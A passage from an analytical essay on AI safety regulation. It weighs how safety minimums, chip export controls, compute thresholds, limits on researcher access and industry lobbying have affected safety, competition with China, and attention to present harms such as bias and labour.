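5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either company has walked away, both get nothing.

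The simplest version ignores capability. Safety starts at 0, the general developer raises it to *g*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *s*. If the companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits are:

General developer: *s*/2 − *g*²

Specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The general developer also adds 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

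Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, which is below the product's existing safety level of 0.5. The general developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the law will make the specialist bring the product up to 0.4. The specialist still earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, so it still takes part. The general developer earns 0.2 without spending anything on safety, which is more than it earned before, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

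The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum required by law | General developer reaches | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

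With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, and the higher one in the table improves safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

The rule on both companies makes the product safer and increases both companies' profits. Without it, each company receives only half of the revenue from its safety work, so each does less than would be best for the two together. They could promise each other to do more, but once the general developer had paid for its share, the specialist would profit by breaking its promise. A law requires both to do the additional work, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

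They prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. The effect can be tiny. In their example, where the companies bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game that includes capability, and found the same effect when the specialist's minimum was just below the level the companies would have reached without it.

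The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator enforces the rule perfectly, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the general developer neglects. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but doubtful for catastrophic risks. A company that makes hospital software can't easily remove information about creating a pathogen from an AI model. Its customers may also pay nothing for protection against an epidemic that would mostly harm other people. In that case neither company would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce the amount they do.

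Nobody has shown that a real AI law has had this effect. The laws that safety advocates worked on hardest, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put their duties on the general developer. In the model, such a rule improves safety but leaves the general developer worse off, so the developer would have a reason to lobby against it. Opponents of SB 1047 often argued that the law should govern harmful uses of AI instead of AI models themselves. The result is therefore evidence more against their alternative than against what the movement asked for.

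The EU's AI Act will eventually put duties on both kinds of company. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but the EU has postponed those for high-risk uses.

### Chip export controls

#### Why the United States imposed them

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and told sellers to expect a refusal. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains that the controls also covered software for designing such chips, machines for making them and parts for those machines.

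The government gave military reasons for the controls. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes the department as saying it wanted to restrict items China used to produce advanced military systems. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to commercial technology, so a chip sold to a Chinese internet company might end up helping the army. A narrower approach had also failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but CSIS reports that the centres kept getting them through shell companies. These military concerns gave officials enough reason to impose the controls, even if they had never considered the risk of human extinction.

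The socialist magazine Jacobin gives the safety movement a much larger role. Its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that the controls gave every sign of having been directed by CSET, Jason Matheny's former centre at Georgetown. CSET researchers had recommended controls on chip-making equipment before 2022, so the claim could be true. But they argued mostly on national security grounds, as did many other people in Washington, and officials could have got the idea from any of them.

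Matheny made a more direct claim about the 2023 update to the controls, telling colleagues at RAND that October that their analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. This deserves the same caution as his claim about Biden's executive order. Overall, there is moderate evidence that people connected to the movement helped design the controls, but only weak evidence that the government adopted them out of fear of catastrophe.

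The AI Diffusion Rule, the measure that looked most like a safety policy, never took full effect. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and it would have restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

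#### Whether they made the rivalry worse

The commenter who replied to Muehlhauser called the controls one of the drivers of an arms race. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) partly supports this, reporting that the controls turned an existing trade war into a battle for technological supremacy and that China retaliated by limiting American access to a growing range of critical minerals. When the United States tightened the controls again in November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

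Retaliation is a harmful side effect of the controls, but it does not show that they made AI more dangerous. The controls would have done that only if they had made developers hurry or governments stop cooperating. China's leaders already considered AI critical to military and economic power, so China and the United States would have competed without the controls. The two governments also kept talking. China signed the Bletchley Declaration about two weeks after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023, and a year later the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

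The export controls may have done more damage to the debate over safety within the United States. They encouraged politicians to think of AI as a race with China, and Trump gave America's lead in that race as his reason for not signing the voluntary safety order in May 2026. However, politicians who wanted to beat China would have wanted to do so even without the controls.

#### Whether they slowed Chinese developers

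In 2022, critics predicted that the controls would help China in the long run. Nvidia, the American chip designer, then had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips. They argued that if the United States kept Nvidia out, Chinese customers would have to buy from Chinese designers, who could use the money to improve. CSIS considered this reasoning sound but incomplete, arguing that the controls on design software and machinery would keep Chinese companies from making competitive chips. Rhodium Group's *All In*, on the 2023 update, described the policy as a big bet that time and innovation favored the United States.

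China has since made some progress in chipmaking. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced chips, and the controls were meant to hold China's factories at about 14 to 16 nanometres. But China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry long before 2022, and it kept favouring domestic chips after the United States relaxed the controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By November 2026 about 600,000 of these chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, but they are not the only reason it wanted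 to replace those suppliers.

A related argument is that the chip shortage made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type designed to comply with the 2022 rules. But if the controls halved a company's supply of computing power, it would have to double its efficiency to break even. If the shortage led it to use each chip 30% better, it would have 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 times the effective computing power it would have had otherwise. Developers with plenty of chips also want to use them efficiently, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

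The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that the controls hinder them but do not cut off their access to American chips. Chinese developers have rented these chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in its neighbours, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China.

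Chinese models remain behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. In September, Artificial Analysis, which compares models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index. Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3, the highest of any openly available model. Neither comparison measures the effect of the controls, because American companies also had more money and started ahead. If the controls worked, the gap would have been smaller without them, but nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller.

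The controls probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but can hardly have stopped them if the gap is only seven months. Whether slowing them made the world safer depends on whether American developers used the extra time to be careful. Anthropic cited its competitors when it weakened its pledge to pause, so at least one American developer felt it had little time to spare.

#### The controls at the end of 2026

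A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives usually try to reassure their investors, so the remark is fairly good evidence that the rule matters. The same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and similar chips to China, but did not explain why.

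The government again justified the new rule on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, but the Trump administration applies that term to AI in general, so it isn't evidence of concern about losing control of a superintelligent machine.

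### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue spare small companies but give developers a reason to stay just below them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* mentions critics who fear that developers will do so.

A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stay below the law's threshold by cutting the run by a tenth, which would make the model only slightly worse. Companies have responded to similar incentives in other areas of regulation. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms stopped growing just short of that number.

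The best-documented case in AI is the chip controls. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was very powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. CSIS concludes that officials put too much weight on this speed and underestimated what developers could do with larger numbers of weaker chips. The government rewrote the threshold in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit below the new one.

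The November 2026 rule creates a similar incentive for data centres. It applies to those that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of what the government calls total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips by Nvidia's published specifications. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting its chips between two connected buildings. But Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could be honest compliance or a way around the rule.

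No developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training to avoid SB 53 or the EU AI Act. A company that wants to stay at the frontier could avoid regulation only once by keeping a model's training below a computing threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, so a developer that stopped at 10^26 operations would soon be far behind. Companies are also unlikely to stay below the revenue threshold on purpose, because one with a leading model would lose much more in sales than it would save on paperwork.

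However, outsiders might not notice a developer that stopped just short of the threshold. Brookings says that no current model has passed 10^26 operations, while Epoch estimates that three models had done so by May 2026. If experts can't agree on which models have passed the threshold, they are unlikely to spot one that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25.

A bigger problem is that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each unit of text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion units, which gives:

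6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch estimated that DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the computing power set by the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers can improve a model by refining it after the main training run or by letting it work longer on each question.

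A compute threshold can make people pay too little attention to models below it, which was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. SB 53 gives Californian officials no such power. A threshold that misses some dangerous models may still be better than no law, because it lets governments identify most of the relevant developers before they release anything.

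### Limits on access to models

AI companies usually forbid customers from getting around a model's safeguards. This makes sense, because someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent may want to make one. But researchers have to try the same tricks to test the safeguards, and the company may close their accounts or, at worst, sue them.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these rules were discouraging independent research. More than 300 researchers and other experts signed a letter in support. In documented cases, companies have shut out people who tested their products. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would produce near-copies of film frames. His tests were about copyright, though, so the ban protected the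 company from embarrassment and was unrelated to catastrophic risk. Nobody has counted how many safety studies researchers abandoned because of such rules, or how often safety was the real reason for the rules.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. They would also promise not to close these people's accounts, with an independent body perhaps deciding who qualifies. The main objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. An independent body could check applicants' identities and past work, but this would slow the process and might favour researchers at famous universities.

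American law has changed little. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 researchers asked the government to exempt AI testing from a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. It refused, partly because it thought the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not remove.

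The EU's code of practice goes further than any of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give some independent evaluators access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. The promise not to retaliate does not cover researchers who were never given access.

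Companies can also withhold a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A model that is good at finding software flaws would help both the people who maintain software and those who attack it. If Anthropic gives some defenders early access, they can fix flaws in their software before another company releases a similar model. Defenders who don't get access may be worse off, since they will have had no time to prepare. To find out whether restricting access did net harm, researchers would need to compare later attacks on organisations that had early access with attacks on similar ones that did not.

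Openly available models avoid these problems, because anyone who has downloaded one can test it without the developer's permission. For example, The Indian Express reports that a study found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models that suggest the developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The researchers could not have found these patterns if the developers had kept the weights secret.

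Many safety advocates want to restrict the release of the most dangerous open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Singh reports that American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open models. A broad ban would take away some of the most capable models that independent researchers can study freely, including to learn how dangerous those models are.

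## Did the focus on catastrophe displace other protections or favour large companies?

Critics of AI safety advocacy say that talk of catastrophe displaces work on harms AI already causes, and that it helps large companies get the regulation they want. A broad ban on open models, for example, would hurt people who study discrimination as well as people who study catastrophe, and it would help companies that sell closed models. But the two charges need separate evidence, because a government can neglect discrimination without helping any company, and can favour large companies while still protecting workers well.

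### What displacement would look like

In the week after the Bletchley summit, AlgorithmWatch said the focus on catastrophe was displacing other protections. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, argued that whoever gets attention also gets power. He accepted that governments should consider future dangers, but thought this cause already had wealthy backers and eager journalists. Meanwhile, workers in Kenya had earned $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. He wanted the new safety institutes to examine labour conditions, data collection and environmental effects too.

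Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, an American research institute, worried more about which remedies politicians would choose than about which problems got attention. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, he predicted that politicians who treated every problem as one of safety would respond with standards, audits and reports. These measures would leave in place the surveillance and the loss of workers' power that he thinks make AI profitable. He compared this with President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence", which led to better-run police forces but made violence that followed the rules look legitimate. The comparison explains Chen's fear but is not evidence that the same thing is happening with AI.

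*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each step in the displacement argument is causal. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, their investment would not have reduced a civil rights budget.

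Displacement could show up in public concern, budgets, the work of public bodies or legislation. The evidence on budgets is thin. Marsh pointed out that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while a leading fund for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million. These figures show that companies can outspend these groups, but they don't show that money moved from one cause to another. If they had not feared extinction from AI, donors influenced by effective altruism might have paid for malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms.

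### Experiments on public concern

The evidence on public concern is much better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Another group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

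The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
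| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they also reported results corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the 0.18-point rise in the table was statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts.

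The 0.42-point fall fits that argument and narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The figures reported for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

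The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weak evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read only five headlines.

### Why officials' priorities can still shift

A person can rate every danger as very serious, but a public body has limited staff to work on them. Suppose an institute has 40 testers, ten of whom work on bias. If ministers move those ten to biological weapons, they displace the work on bias, even if every voter is as worried about bias as before. If ministers hire ten more people to work on weapons instead, they don't displace any existing work.

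A few ministers and advisers make such decisions, and their idea of who counts as an expert matters more than average opinion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that how a field is defined affects whom politicians consult. They argue that AI safety should cover every harm from AI, including discrimination and loss of privacy, because separating these from catastrophic harms is arbitrary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that a focus on catastrophe distracts individuals, but don't show whether it affects institutions' agendas and funding.

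### The British institute drops bias

Britain's AI institute is the clearest example of a public body giving up work on a present harm. The government launched it in November 2023 with a promise to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

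It is unclear how much work on bias the institute stopped. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). If Hogarth was right, the government mostly withdrew a public promise to work on bias, which still mattered to groups who wanted to hold the institute to it.

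Ministers also included present dangers in the institute's work, alongside future ones. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed its subjects as including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, the last two of which are already common. The institute set up a new team on criminal misuse.

The timing counts against the safety movement as the main cause of the narrower remit. The movement's influence on the British government was greatest in 2023, when the institute's remit included bias. The government removed bias from the remit in 2025, when it was stressing economic growth and trying to stay close to the US government. The movement may have contributed indirectly, since the institute's early leaders had built it around tests for dangerous abilities, which made bias easier to drop. There is strong evidence that the remit narrowed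 but only weak evidence that safety advocacy caused it.

### Laws on present harms

American states kept passing laws on present harms while safety advocates were campaigning, so legislators evidently had time for present harms as well as frontier safety. In 2025, states passed 67 laws on deepfakes, while only California and New York passed frontier safety laws.

Deepfake laws are an easy test, though, because almost nobody defends fake sexual images. Chen was worried about surveillance and labour, where companies have more to lose. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. SB 7 would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom objected that it was too broad and would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. Employers' opposition explains the veto better than SB 53 does. Legislators were not ignoring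 the subject, since Colorado had passed its law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

The critics have a better example in Europe. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, but not those for the most powerful models. Under one chapter of its code of practice, developers must always assess four severe risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that protections for human rights became optional over successive drafts. Members of the safety movement helped lead the drafting of that chapter, so they may bear some responsibility.

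But Birhane and colleagues blame industry for weakening the code, and companies had their own reasons to want fewer duties. To test the movement's role, researchers would need to find out who asked for weaker human rights provisions. If only companies did, the movement probably displaced nothing. The critics would have a strong case if the people leading the drafting gave up those provisions to protect the ones on catastrophe.

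### How regulation can favour large companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". This kind of regulatory capture is a particular danger in AI because the technology changes quickly, and a few companies hold most of the resources and know much more than officials do.

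Costly rules can help an industry's largest companies by hurting smaller rivals more. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% for one with $20 million. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, fears that safety campaigners help large companies without meaning to. It calls such campaigners "Baptists", after an old story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to close.

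Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. The most useful study for comparing these possibilities is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews, mostly with American experts from government, research and advocacy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to protect, which is a less convincing reason now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence industry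 had.

The experts named agenda-setting more often than any other way for companies to gain influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Some gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples, because such promises shape officials' ideas of what a law should look like. One former congressional staffer said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. The study reports opinions from a small sample, and its lead author was a fellow at RAND, which had helped with Biden's executive order. But the interviewees came from a range of backgrounds.

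Two larger studies looked at public records. In one, Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the first three AI summits, and found 249 instances of tactics that can lead to capture. Of the 11 arguments they identified that companies and officials used to justify these tactics, the most common was that regulation stifles innovation, and none was about catastrophic risk. This is some evidence against Kayser-Bril's argument that the industry defends itself by flooding public debate with potential future risks. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers were looking for justifications, and a speech about extinction might distract officials without justifying anything. The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100.

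*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to American agencies. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that companies were overwhelming officials with technical information. However, the study did not cover private meetings, where companies can also influence officials.

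### Who the safety laws burden

SB 53 is harder on large companies than on small ones, which is evidence against the claim that the safety movement helped large companies keep small ones out. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on them. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

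OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, although they could have handled its paperwork far more easily than a start-up could. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newcomer, supported it. The companies would have taken different positions if they had all expected the bill to protect the market leaders. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

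In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. This is the best example for those who suspect that the leading companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition, because licences can keep new companies out of a market. Some safety advocates wanted licences too. But Congress never created such a system, and OpenAI later opposed SB 53, a much milder bill.

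There is better evidence that companies weakened the laws. Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 and cut its penalties well below those in SB 1047, changes that large companies had reason to welcome. Safety advocates had asked for the stricter versions, but the voluntary frameworks they had promoted also gave legislators a mild model to copy.

### When the two camps worked together

The 2025 fight over the federal moratorium on state AI laws shows how the two agendas can help each other. The moratorium threatened laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as laws on catastrophic risk, so people who cared about either had a reason to oppose it. Shortly before the Senate vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with Ted Cruz, saying it could let large technology companies continue to exploit children and artists. The Senate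 then removed the moratorium.

Concern about present harms therefore helped save the states' power to regulate catastrophic ones. If the moratorium had become law, California might not have enacted SB 53 three months later. SB 53 was a joint effort, since one of its sponsors was mainly concerned with concentrated economic power. The law includes plans for a public computing cluster, which could give researchers an alternative to renting computers from large companies.

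Chen advises people who care about present harms not to join a broad coalition for AI safety, because they may have to give up their more ambitious demands. Laws on present harms and catastrophic risk can also be targeted together, as when President Trump's December 2025 order threatened state laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

Safety campaigners may still have reason to seek such alliances. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They add that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, so they were partly assessing their own side's tactics. If other campaigners follow their advice, the movement will talk more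 about present harms, but rights groups may then have to compete with it over which remedies to demand.
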